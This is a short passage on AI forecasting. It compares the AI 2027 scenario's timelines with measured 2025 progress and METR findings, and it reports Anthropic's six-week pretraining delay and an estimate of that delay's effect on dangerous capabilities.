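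The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. But the *AI 2027* team interprets METR's report as showing that AI's contribution to research in November was five months ahead of the scenario.

All of the team's dates assume that companies go as fast as they can, much as ERDA's fusion dates assumed that Congress would pay. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay.
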